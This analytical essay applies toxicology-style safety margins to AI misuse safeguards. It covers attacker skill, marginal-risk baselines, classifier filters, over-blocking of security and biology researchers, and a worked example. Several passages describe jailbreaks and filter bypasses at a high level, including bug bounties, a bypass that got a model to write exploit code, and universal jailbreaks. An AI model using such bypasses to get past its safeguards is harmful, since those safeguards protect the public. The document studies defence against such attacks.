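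Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, from industries such as aerospace. In those industries, work on the argument starts at the design stage and continues until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly rely on testers having found nothing dangerous in the finished model. Feakins and colleagues object that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, rather than because test flights end without a crash. If a field borrows a method without the parts that made it work, the method's record elsewhere is no reason to trust it. A factor of 10 has the same problem, because the evidence for it comes from chemicals.

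### What carries over

Toxicologists give each gap its own factor, so they can replace one without revising the others. Buhl and colleagues' sample argument for an AI system similarly has one buffer for a year of better prompts and tools, and another for additional training that uses more than 10% of the original run's computing power. Once improvements exceed these buffers, the developer has to write a new argument. A developer with a single overall margin would find it harder to tell which assumption had failed.

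MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that any list of warning signs for frontier AI will be incomplete, perhaps fatally. A list of gaps has the same weakness. The practical answer is to leave some margin for unlisted gaps, as the original factor of 100 did, although no one can know whether that margin is enough.

The default carries over as a burden of proof, but not as a number. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Under that rule, an inconclusive test leaves the stricter safeguards in place, as happened with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI similarly says that if a model may be hiding its abilities during tests, testers should either find a method that overcomes this or use "a conservative upper bound" on the model's results.

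AI companies could also follow the WHO framework by stating their protection goal separately from their confidence in meeting it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company's policy it scored less than 25% for defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders can verify. If a developer said it was 90% confident that its model no more than doubled a novice's chance of making a weapon, critics could argue that doubling was too much or that the tests didn't justify 90% confidence.

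Finally, data should be able to raise or lower a factor, as they did for boron and PFOA. Better prompts may reveal that a model is more capable than its score suggested, while a laboratory trial may show that people gain less from it than a written test implied. A developer benefits commercially from results that lower the factor, so it should have to report both kinds.

### The most capable attacker

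A population percentile is the wrong target for misuse safeguards. A limit that protects 99% of people from a chemical prevents most of the harm, because illness in the other 1% doesn't harm anyone else. But if safeguards stop 99% of attackers, the remaining 1% can harm everyone else, and one attacker may be enough to do so.

Suppose that skill among would-be attackers is lognormal with a geometric standard deviation of 2, which puts about two-thirds of them between half and twice the median. The 95th percentile is then 3.1 times the median, and 50 attackers in 1,000 exceed it. The level that only 1 in 1,000 exceeds lies 3.09 standard deviations above the middle:

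2^3.09 ≈ 8.5

The best of 1,000 attackers is therefore about 8.5 times as skilled as the median one (the typical best is slightly higher, at 9.2 times). A developer who wants to be 95% sure that nobody in the group exceeds the chosen level must choose a higher one. The table gives both levels as multiples of the median.

| Number of attackers | Level that one of them exceeds on average | Level with a 95% chance that none exceeds it |
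|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 19 | 30 |

The standard deviation of 2 is invented, and changing it to 3 would raise the 8.5 to 30. A more robust conclusion is that the margin should grow with the number of people who have access, so a margin that suits a few hundred vetted users may be too small for a public chatbot.

The risk from a model depends on how much each kind of attacker could do with it. The most skilled attackers are not always the main concern, because an expert may need little help from a model. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) therefore models attackers in tiers, from OC1 for a phishing scenario up to OC5 for espionage. For models that could help create novel weapons, Anthropic likewise recommends basing security against theft on the strongest plausible attackers.

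Attackers also adapt to safeguards, whereas a chemical doesn't become more toxic when a regulator sets a limit. They can share what they learn too. Anthropic thinks large numbers of people are more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets around a model's safeguards) than through theft. If the best of 1,000 attackers publishes such a trick, the other 999 can use it without the skill to find it.

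Testers therefore have to attack a safeguard at least as well as the best real attacker would, and keep doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) acknowledges that the company may need to stop more sophisticated attackers than its existing tests could simulate. Those tests included a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met its goal of building an internal method at least as good as all the bounty participants combined.

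### Rare catastrophes and missing scales

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, partly because both could cause a catastrophe. Toxicologists more often deal with a rate of illness. If a pollutant kills 1,000 people every year, researchers can measure its effect. A 1% annual chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people has the same average toll, but there is about a 90% chance that a decade would pass without an attack. A developer should therefore express its protection goal as the yearly probability of an event of a given size, and should treat a few years without an attack as weak evidence that the risk is low.

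Capability also has no unit comparable to milligrams per kilogram. Halving a dose has a clear meaning, but scoring 36% on a virology test doesn't mean a model is half as dangerous as one that scores 72%, so dividing a test score by 10 makes no sense. A developer can apply a multiplier to quantities such as uplift, the length of task a model can complete, or effective compute, but still has to judge how each relates to harm, which is where Anthropic's sixfold buffer failed.

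Safeguards also come in steps. EPA can set a limit of 0.10 or 0.11, but a developer usually chooses among a few packages, such as refusals alone, refusals with classifiers, or access for vetted users only. Whether a margin is 3 or 4 matters little if both lead to the same package. Control banding, which is also on the *International AI Safety Report*'s list, may be a better model for this part of the decision. Employers who use it assign a chemical to one of a few hazard bands, each with standard precautions, instead of calculating an exact exposure limit. Only the safeguards come in steps, though, and Anthropic dropped a commitment to prepare tests one safety level ahead partly because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

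### Shared errors and few test cases

If testers use poor prompts or too few attempts, they may underestimate a model on every test. Suppose five tests each estimate the same capability with a spread of a factor of 3. If their errors are independent, averaging the estimates on a log scale reduces the spread to a factor of about 1.6. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, the spread falls only to about 2.7, so five tests are barely better than one.

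Toxicologists face shared errors too, but they can compare results from different species and independent laboratories. An AI developer can get some of the same benefit by having separate teams test a model with different methods. The developer should also add a single allowance for weak elicitation to the combined result, since averaging the teams' results won't remove this error.

The lack of past cases is harder to fix. Dourson and Stara could check a factor of 10 against hundreds of past studies. AI has only a few cases with both a forecast and an outcome, such as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and those outcomes are test results rather than attacks. Even if a factor had been large enough in all of ten cases, the true share of cases in which it is large enough could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the share is at least 95%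 would take 59 cases without a failure, and models from the same company hardly count as independent cases. Any default number for AI is therefore a convention for now, much as the factor of 100 was in 1954. Developers should record their forecasts so that someone can eventually check the number against outcomes.

### Hosted models and released weights

Safe doses can stay in place for decades, as EPA's limit for ethylbenzene did, whereas a company that hosts its own model can often change the safeguards within days. Anthropic's 2024 plans included retraining classifiers on new jailbreaks and, where a fix would take longer, adjusting the model's instructions in the meantime. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts hosted models with released weights, which a developer can't effectively withdraw.

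The margin for a hosted model therefore has to last only until the developer would notice a problem and respond. The margin for released weights should be much larger, because it has to cover every later improvement in tools and fine-tuning. If thieves copy a hosted model's weights, the developer can't fix the copies, and a quick fix doesn't help against misuse that nobody detects.

### The baseline for marginal risk

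Toxicologists compare treated animals with untreated ones. AI developers likewise try to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, but they disagree about what the baseline should be. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers do not consistently specify which one they use.

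Some definitions fix a date. OpenAI compares help for novices with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses as its baseline a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) goes further and estimates what the risk would be if no one used language models, based on historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgment. But *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' policies, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, also referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models.

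The case for counting competitors' models is that if anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, blocking the same requests burdens honest users and stops few attackers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds minimal risk if it replicates cheap, accessible capabilities. It also says that a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm the model could do later, for example after someone fine-tunes it.

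Weakening one company's safeguards leaves misuse risk unchanged only if attackers know about a competitor's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. The company would also have to judge the competitor's model and safeguards from outside, although it can struggle to judge its own.

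Even accurate comparisons with existing models can let risk build up. Suppose developers agree that doubling an attacker's chance of success is unacceptable, and each new model raises that chance to 1.2 times what the best existing model allows. After four releases, the chance is 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1 times what it was without AI, though no single release came close to doubling it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* calls this a "slippery slope" for open-weight releases. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) prefers marginal to total risk for dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, but warns against counting models that competitors are expected to release. Each company might then behave recklessly because it expected the others to.

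*marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, makes a blunter objection. It describes a hypothetical virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, or about 11% over a year. With ten such laboratories, the yearly chance is about 70%, and closing one would reduce it only to 66%. Each laboratory's marginal contribution has fallen from 11 percentage points to 4, although none has become safer. The analogy fits accidents better than misuse, because every careless laboratory is a separate source of accidents, while an attacker who has one suitable model may gain little from another.

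Other industries rarely accept a competitor's poor record as an excuse for weak safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company cut its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Toxicology supports the same conclusion. When EPA reviewed chlorpyrifos, it added up exposure from all sources, so each source left less of the safe dose for the others.

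This dispute is best read as showing that developers need both baselines, for different decisions. A fixed pre-AI baseline should determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold, because otherwise the threshold rises with every release. The models already available matter when a developer decides whether a particular safeguard would still prevent anything. The argument that it wouldn't is strong if the alternative is an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw, but weak if it is a hosted model whose owner could quickly fix its safeguards. Anthropic's current policy makes this argument harder to use quietly, because the company must also report the absolute risk. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve the Risk Report.

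## What stricter safeguards achieve and what they cost

Misuse safeguards range from training a model to refuse harmful requests to not releasing it at all. Developers have published useful figures on how often testers get past filters and how many requests the filters block. Far fewer figures exist for the stricter measures, and the attacks that any safeguard prevents are hard to count.

### Trained refusals and filters

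Trained refusals are the simplest safeguard to run because they need no separate system, but their quality varies widely. The updated variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused all of SecureBio's requests for help with evading screening, even without classifiers. The safeguards in Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) when US and UK government evaluators asked it to, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

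The best measurements are of filters, the classifiers that check requests and answers. Anthropic's early version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 ordinary conversations and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes successors that need less compute. The latest works in two stages. First, a very simple classifier scores the model's internal activity as the model writes. This adds almost no computation because the model has already produced that activity. If the score is high, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system refuses if the combined score is high enough.

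Testers tried to make each version answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table counts a bypass as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Serious bypasses | Attempts | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
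| Older filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage filter | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage filter that reads internal activity | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the older filters added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model, the latest version adds less than 1%. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own figure for the older design is 0.073%, which suggests a much smaller gain.

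The gain in security is also uncertain. At the older filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious bypasses, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Nobody found a bypass of the latest version that got answers to all eight questions, whereas four bypasses of the older filters did, and this is better evidence of a gain. Experts outside the bounty programme did find such bypasses for the earlier two-stage version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

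The one serious bypass of the latest version took 30 hours to find. Testing of that version took about 1,700 hours in total, roughly one person's working year, and a patient group could put in that much time. The filters therefore make misuse slower and harder but don't rule it out.

Getting past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Two methods that Cunningham and colleagues tried lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Because the drop depends on the method, attackers have a reason to keep looking for one that makes the answers less bad.

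### Blocked by mistake and blocked on purpose

Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5 cover much more than weapons questions. In an internal test, the cybersecurity filter stopped the model from making any progress on offensive tasks, according to The Hacker News (2026), although the test included no attempts to evade the filter. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and the model did not comply with any harmful single request.

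Part of this strength comes from blocking requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests a "safety margin" and says the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. This margin allows for the filter's mistakes and is separate from the margin below a capability threshold, which allows for mistakes in estimating what the model can do. A developer who widens both accepts the downsides of caution twice, which may be justified, but each decision needs its own reason.

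Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Its filters are meant to block the most harmful requests, such as writing ransomware, and allow clearly benign ones, such as debugging. They also block most of what professional penetration testers do, because breaking into a client's network with permission looks the same as breaking in without it. Anthropic planned to keep this block until it could better limit access to people it trusts. The fourth group is low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects the filters to allow many of these requests, but they still block a large fraction.

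Security researchers ran into both mistaken and deliberate blocks. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, saying that the model refused even to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, said that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. That block was a mistake, because Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use. A better classifier could prevent such mistakes, but it would not help penetration testers whose work Anthropic blocks on purpose.

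Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, while the latest weapons filter refused 0.05% of requests. The two rates aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests. If a session contained 50 requests and each had an independent 0.05% chance of a refusal, about 2.5% of sessions would include one. Fable 5's filters are probably stricter, because they cover more subjects, but these two rates can't show by how much.

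Some users also pay for refusals. Anthropic bills for requests that its biology filter blocks before the model writes anything, but not for those that its cybersecurity filter blocks at that stage. The charge is meant to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. The company says the categories it bills for had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.

The most disruptive block of 2026 came from the US government. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers then bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. On 12 June the government restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its counterpart with weaker safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

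Anthropic says that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, people around the world lost access to a general-purpose model for almost three weeks because of a bypass that gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but testing other models is the right way to check how much a bypass adds. The company then trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags ordinary coding more often.

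Biologists have waited longer for a fix. AI researchers objected at launch when biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions were rerouted to an older model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. The August update fixed many everyday questions but not professional research. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* gives an idea of what researchers may be missing. While the company's most capable model blocked life science research, it reported results on tasks typical of early drug development, obtained partly with Mythos models. It also notes that many of the obstacles to faster drug development are policy and operational bottlenecks, so a few months without the model need not delay a medicine by as long.

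### Account monitoring and verified access

Monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can catch people whose individual requests seem harmless. In September 2026, Anthropic reported finding about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). In the five cases it described in detail, monitoring found users whom the other safeguards had not stopped. These users had got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work.

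The amount of harm this prevented is much harder to estimate. Anthropic could not tell whether the people involved meant harm or were doing legitimate science, so the 35 could include many false alarms. The number of cases that monitoring missed is also unknown.

Staff costs are almost as unclear. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams, but it didn't give the numbers. It later began creating a team to watch around the clock for reports of new bypasses.

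Verified access is meant to reduce the burden on professionals by relaxing the filters for people the developer has checked. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a programme that lets vetted security teams use its Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks, with access to Mythos-class models to follow. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the company's similar programme for life scientists was still invitation-only in September, so it did not help biologists without an invitation.

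Anthropic also lets security teams use the output of Mythos 5 without interacting with the model directly. Customers can have it scan code they own and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches. They can't ask it to write an exploit. This looks like the most promising of the three arrangements because it requires much less trust in the user, but it only works for tasks that someone has built a product for. Anthropic added $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers.

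It is too early to say how well these programmes work. Anthropic's August announcement gives no figures for how many applicants it accepts, how long they wait, or how often verified users are still blocked. Price can exclude people too. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* argues that Mythos has widened the divide between security teams that can afford it and those that can't.

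A developer can verify users' identities more easily than their intentions. The users in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists, so they might have passed a check of their credentials alone. The developer still has to monitor verified users, perhaps more closely than others, because verified users face weaker filters.

### Removing dangerous training data

Filters and account checks do little to prevent misuse of a model whose weights anyone can download, since users can run it without them. A developer can instead try to make the model itself less capable of harm. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do.

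| Model | Score on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cut undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points), but it met Moonshot's stated aim by lowering the model's score from above its open rival's to below it. That aim has the weakness of any comparison with models already available. The released model can still exploit far more flaws than its predecessor could.

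The effect on a long attack could be larger. If an attack needed five such exploits in a row, with one independent attempt at each, the chance of completing it would fall from 0.905⁵ ≈ 61% to 0.81⁵ ≈ 35%. The drop would be much smaller for an attacker who could retry.

The effect was probably small in part because much of the skill needed to write an exploit is ordinary programming skill. Another possible reason is that Moonshot made the cuts late in training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as sharing its predecessor's base and differing mainly in later training, so it may have kept whatever the base had already learned about hacking. This one case can't show what removing the material from the start would achieve, or how easily someone could restore the lost skill by further training.

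The cuts seem to harm honest users only modestly. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A score for the version without the cuts would be better evidence, since that version might have scored higher. But defenders who write exploits to prove that a flaw matters lose the same ability that attackers do.

Blocked users can also switch to models like these. Kimi K3 was a weak substitute for the leading models. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5, according to NIST. But Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found it substantially more reliable in long hacking sessions than the open-weight models Irregular had tested before. Within months, K3.1 Pro improved on it greatly. Some defenders and attackers whom Fable 5 refuses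 have probably switched, but no one seems to have counted either group.

Filters may have temporarily slowed the open models. A US official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers, and The Decoder suggests this could explain why K3 was good at general tasks but weak at hacking, since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking answers. If this conjecture is right, the benefit was brief, because by October Moonshot had a version that solved 90.5% of its exploit test.

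### Holding a model back

A developer can also release a model in stages. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, so they could find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available. It is unknown how many attacks this head start prevented. Staged release suits cybersecurity well because fixes made before wider release remain in place afterwards. It offers less in biology, where defenders may need years to prepare a vaccine or stockpile equipment.

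The strictest safeguard is not to release the model. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. The pause delayed some launches. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

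The six weeks in the headline refer to Anthropic's separate decision to delay training its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The pause on releases has no published end date.

In June, Anthropic made an imprecise biology filter very broad and released the model anyway. In November it held new models back entirely, which deprives users of all their benefits instead of only those in biology and security. The quoted explanation could mean that the filters let too much through, or that they would have had to block too much to be safe. The first would be a stronger reason to wait, because a developer can usually correct excessive blocking after release. Outsiders could judge the decision if they had figures for both kinds of error.

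The downside of waiting depends on what competitors do. Leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage of Amodei's essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A pause of several months could therefore leave the public with an equally capable model from a company with weaker filters. Investors did not seem worried. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the day, though investors were reacting to both delays at once.

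### The dispute over precaution

In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued that cautious risk estimates misdirect effort because they make poorly understood risks look larger than well-understood ones. Suppose one kind of misuse causes an average of 10 incidents a year and another causes 4, but the cautious estimates are 15 for the first and 20 for the second. If the incidents are equally harmful and a safety team could halve either kind, working on the first would prevent 5 incidents a year and working on the second only 2. A team that ranked them by the cautious estimates would choose the second.

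Cass Sunstein objected more broadly in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions create risks of their own, so regulators can't decide what to do by following a rule to avoid risk. For example, slow drug approval protects patients from side effects but also leaves some of them untreated.

In *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), Adam Finkel argued that critics of conservatism had not shown that risk estimates were too high overall, since some of the assumptions behind them understate the risk, for example by leaving out unusually susceptible people. The later finding that a factor of 100 is too small for roughly 15 to 20% of chemicals supports this argument. Finkel also argued that underestimating a risk can be worse than overestimating it.

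Uncertainty is also a mathematical reason for caution, because the average of a lognormal quantity rises quickly relative to its median as uncertainty grows. If the 95th percentile is 100 times the median, the average is about 50 times the median, near the 92nd percentile. A regulator who wants to minimise average harm, with no extra caution, would then use an estimate about half as large as the conservative 95th-percentile one. Estimates of harm from AI misuse are probably at least that uncertain.

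The AI evidence supports Sunstein most clearly in cybersecurity, where blocked requests would often have helped someone protect a system. The number of flaws that stayed open as a result is unknown, so this evidence doesn't show that the strict filters did more harm than good. If Anthropic's account is right, the June suspension is a plausible example of the misdirected effort that Nichols and Zeckhauser describe. Their general claim is hard to test without knowing what the people who moved to safeguards work would otherwise have done.

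At least for cyberattacks, the evidence on whether the cautious estimates were too high favors Finkel's side. The AI Security Institute repeatedly raised its forecasts of cyber capability in 2026, and OpenAI's precautionary treatment of Astra proved right within weeks. In biology the record is mixed, since forecasters overestimated how many novices would complete laboratory work with AI's help. There is little evidence either way about harm from safeguards that are too weak, which was Finkel's main worry.

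Better filters also make strict safeguards easier to justify because they block fewer harmless requests, as Anthropic's August update did for everyday biology questions. The legitimate requests that are still blocked come mostly from professionals whose requests look the same as an attacker's, and no classifier given only the request can tell the two apart.

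## Setting a margin for a model, with a worked example

The method that WHO/IPCS recommends for chemicals can also produce a margin for an AI model. Toxicologists take most of their distributions from past studies, though, while an AI developer has to guess most of them. The procedure has eight steps:

1. State the protection goal, including the baseline for comparison, and derive a threshold from it.
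2. Pick the point of departure, which is a measured test result, and estimate its spread.
3. List the gaps between the test and real misuse, and give each one a median and a spread.
4. Combine them into a central estimate and a range.
5. Choose the coverage.
6. Compare the estimate at that coverage with the threshold.
7. Pick the mildest safeguards that meet the goal.
8. Record the reasons for every choice.

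The developer should settle the goal, the threshold and the coverage before it sees any results. Otherwise it can adjust them until the model passes.

The developer and all the numbers in the following example are invented. The numbers illustrate how the method works and aren't estimates for any real model.

### From an acceptable risk to a threshold

The developer worries that a small group with basic training in biology could use its model to make a known biological weapon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that companies first decide how much risk they would accept, then use that figure to help set capability thresholds. Suppose the developer accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that such a group succeeds, and experts put the chance without AI at 1 in 50,000. The model may then multiply the chance by at most

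(1 ÷ 10,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 50,000) = 5

so the threshold is an uplift of 5. This assumes that the model doesn't tempt more groups to try. If it doubled the number of attempts, the largest acceptable uplift would be 2.5.

The goal also has to specify who the attackers are and what counts as uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) shows how a company can set these definitions in advance. The team, mostly from Amazon, defined a non-expert in biology as someone with at least one college-level course but no degree in the subject. It limited the study to attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties and compared people who had the model with people who had only public tools. The model's instructions sometimes earned ratings comparable to an expert teacher's, but the study confirmed material uplift only for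 radiological weapons. Without a rule set in advance, a company could have called the same results alarming or reassuring.

The rule counts uplift as material only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. This is a weakness because a small trial can miss a dangerous uplift, so a developer that finds no significant uplift should still look at the upper end of the range.

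### Combining the gaps

In the fictional developer's trial, volunteers did 1.5 times as well with the model as without it. The trial was small, so the result has a spread of 1.6, which puts its 95th percentile at 2.4.

| Quantity | Median | Spread | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured uplift | 1.5 | 1.6 | Few participants |
| Elicitation | 1.3 | 1.5 | Attackers may get more out of the model than volunteers did |
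| Later improvement | 1.2 | 1.5 | Tools and prompts will improve before the next test |
| Attacker skill | 1.0 | 2 | Attackers may gain more or less than volunteers |
| Transfer to real tasks | 0.7 | 2 | Help with a written plan may not carry over to a laboratory |

A median above 1 means that the model is probably more dangerous than its score suggests. The central estimate is the product of the medians:

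1.5 × 1.3 × 1.2 × 1.0 × 0.7 ≈ 1.64

If the errors are lognormal and independent, the spreads combine by the same rule as for chemicals:

log S = √((log 1.6)² + 2 × (log 1.5)² + 2 × (log 2)²) ≈ 0.53, so S ≈ 3.4

The 95th percentile is therefore 1.64 × 3.4 ≈ 5.6. At the 5th percentile, about 0.5, the model would hinder attackers, who could stop using it. There is about a 7% chance that the true uplift exceeds 5.

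Multiplying the five upper bounds instead gives

2.4 × 1.95 × 1.8 × 2 × 1.4 ≈ 23.6

This is also the 95th percentile if the errors are fully correlated, meaning that whenever one quantity is unusually high, all the others are too.

Running a new trial for every version of a model would take too long. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes predicting a new version's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction exceeds a set level. A developer could use such a prediction as its starting point, but should give it a wider uncertainty range than a measured result.

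### Choosing the coverage

The developer now has to decide how far up the range to look. Suppose that guarding against too low an uplift costs U for each unit of error, and guarding against too high an uplift costs O. Raising the guarded level slightly saves U if the true uplift is higher and wastes O if it is lower. The developer should keep raising the level until the expected saving equals the expected waste, which happens when

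coverage = U ÷ (U + O)

If under-protection is 19 times as bad as over-protection, the best coverage is 19 ÷ 20, or 95%. Shops can use the same rule to decide how many newspapers to stock, given what they lose on an unsold copy and on a missed sale. The table shows this rule applied to the fictional model.

| Cost of under-protection relative to over-protection | Coverage | Uplift to guard against | Safeguards |
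|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 1.6 | Ordinary |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 2.7 | Ordinary |
| 9 to 1 | 90% | 4.3 | Ordinary |
| 19 to 1 | 95% | 5.6 | Strict |
| 99 to 1 | 99% | 9.3 | Strict |

The decision changes at a ratio of about 14 to 1, so two people who agree about the model's capabilities can still disagree about its safeguards. The developer loses business when safeguards are too strict, while other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack, so the developer's ratio is probably lower than society's. This is a good reason for a regulator to set the coverage.

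The formula assumes that losses grow in proportion to the error, but losses from catastrophes don't. A slightly higher uplift could turn a failed plot into a pandemic. If nobody can put an upper limit on the loss, the cost ratio has no limit either, and the coverage approaches 100%. Every model would then need the strictest safeguards available, whatever its test results, and the formula would no longer help anyone choose between safeguards.

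Capping the loss only partly solves the problem. Suppose over-protection costs $10 million, and a model past the threshold with only ordinary safeguards has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $1 billion and the ratio is 100 to 1. If it would cost $10 trillion, the ratio is 1,000 to 1, and the uplift to guard against rises from about 9 to about 16. No data can establish which estimate of the catastrophe's cost is right.

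For catastrophes, it is better to cap the probability first and compare costs only below the cap. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how the UK regulates nuclear plants this way. A yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For risks in between, many industries require further reductions unless the costs would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefits. The fictional developer's limit of 1 in 10,000 per year is a cap of this kind. The 95% coverage is then a policy choice about how sure the developer should be that the model's risk stays under the cap, and the cost formula can't justify it.

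If the distributions are right, a cap on probability calls for the average uplift, not a high percentile. The average here is about 2.2, which gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 23,000, comfortably within the goal. But the distributions are guesses, and the developer will probably reuse them for its next several models, so an error in them would not average out.

### Safeguards and the record

At 95% coverage, the estimate of 5.6 exceeds the threshold of 5, so the developer applies strict safeguards. The developer only needs to lower the estimate by about 11%, but safeguards come in packages, and the mildest package that achieves this may lower it by much more.

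The developer then has to estimate how much uplift remains with the safeguards on. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out one way to do this. Red-teamers, who attack the safeguards on the developer's behalf, record how much effort they need to get answers to harmful requests. The developer compares this with the effort the answers would save an attacker. If getting past the safeguards takes 300 hours and the answers save 200, the attacker would do better without the model. When the comparison is less clear, the developer can combine the red-teamers' results with an estimate of how long attackers would persist, and calculate the expected harm.

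The record should include the reason for each median and spread, and the evidence that would change them. The EU's Code, which Future of Life Institute reproduces, also asks developers to describe how they decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. For the fictional model, the developer could record that the estimate no longer holds if better prompting more than doubles the measured uplift, because the 95th percentile of the elicitation gap is only 1.95.

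### What another study could change

Attacker skill and transfer to real tasks each account for about 32% of the combined uncertainty (measured by squared logarithms). The trial result accounts for 15%, and elicitation and later improvement for 11% each. Repeating the trial with thousands of volunteers would therefore help little. Even if it confirmed the 1.5 exactly, the 95th percentile would fall only to 5.1, and the strict safeguards would stay in place.

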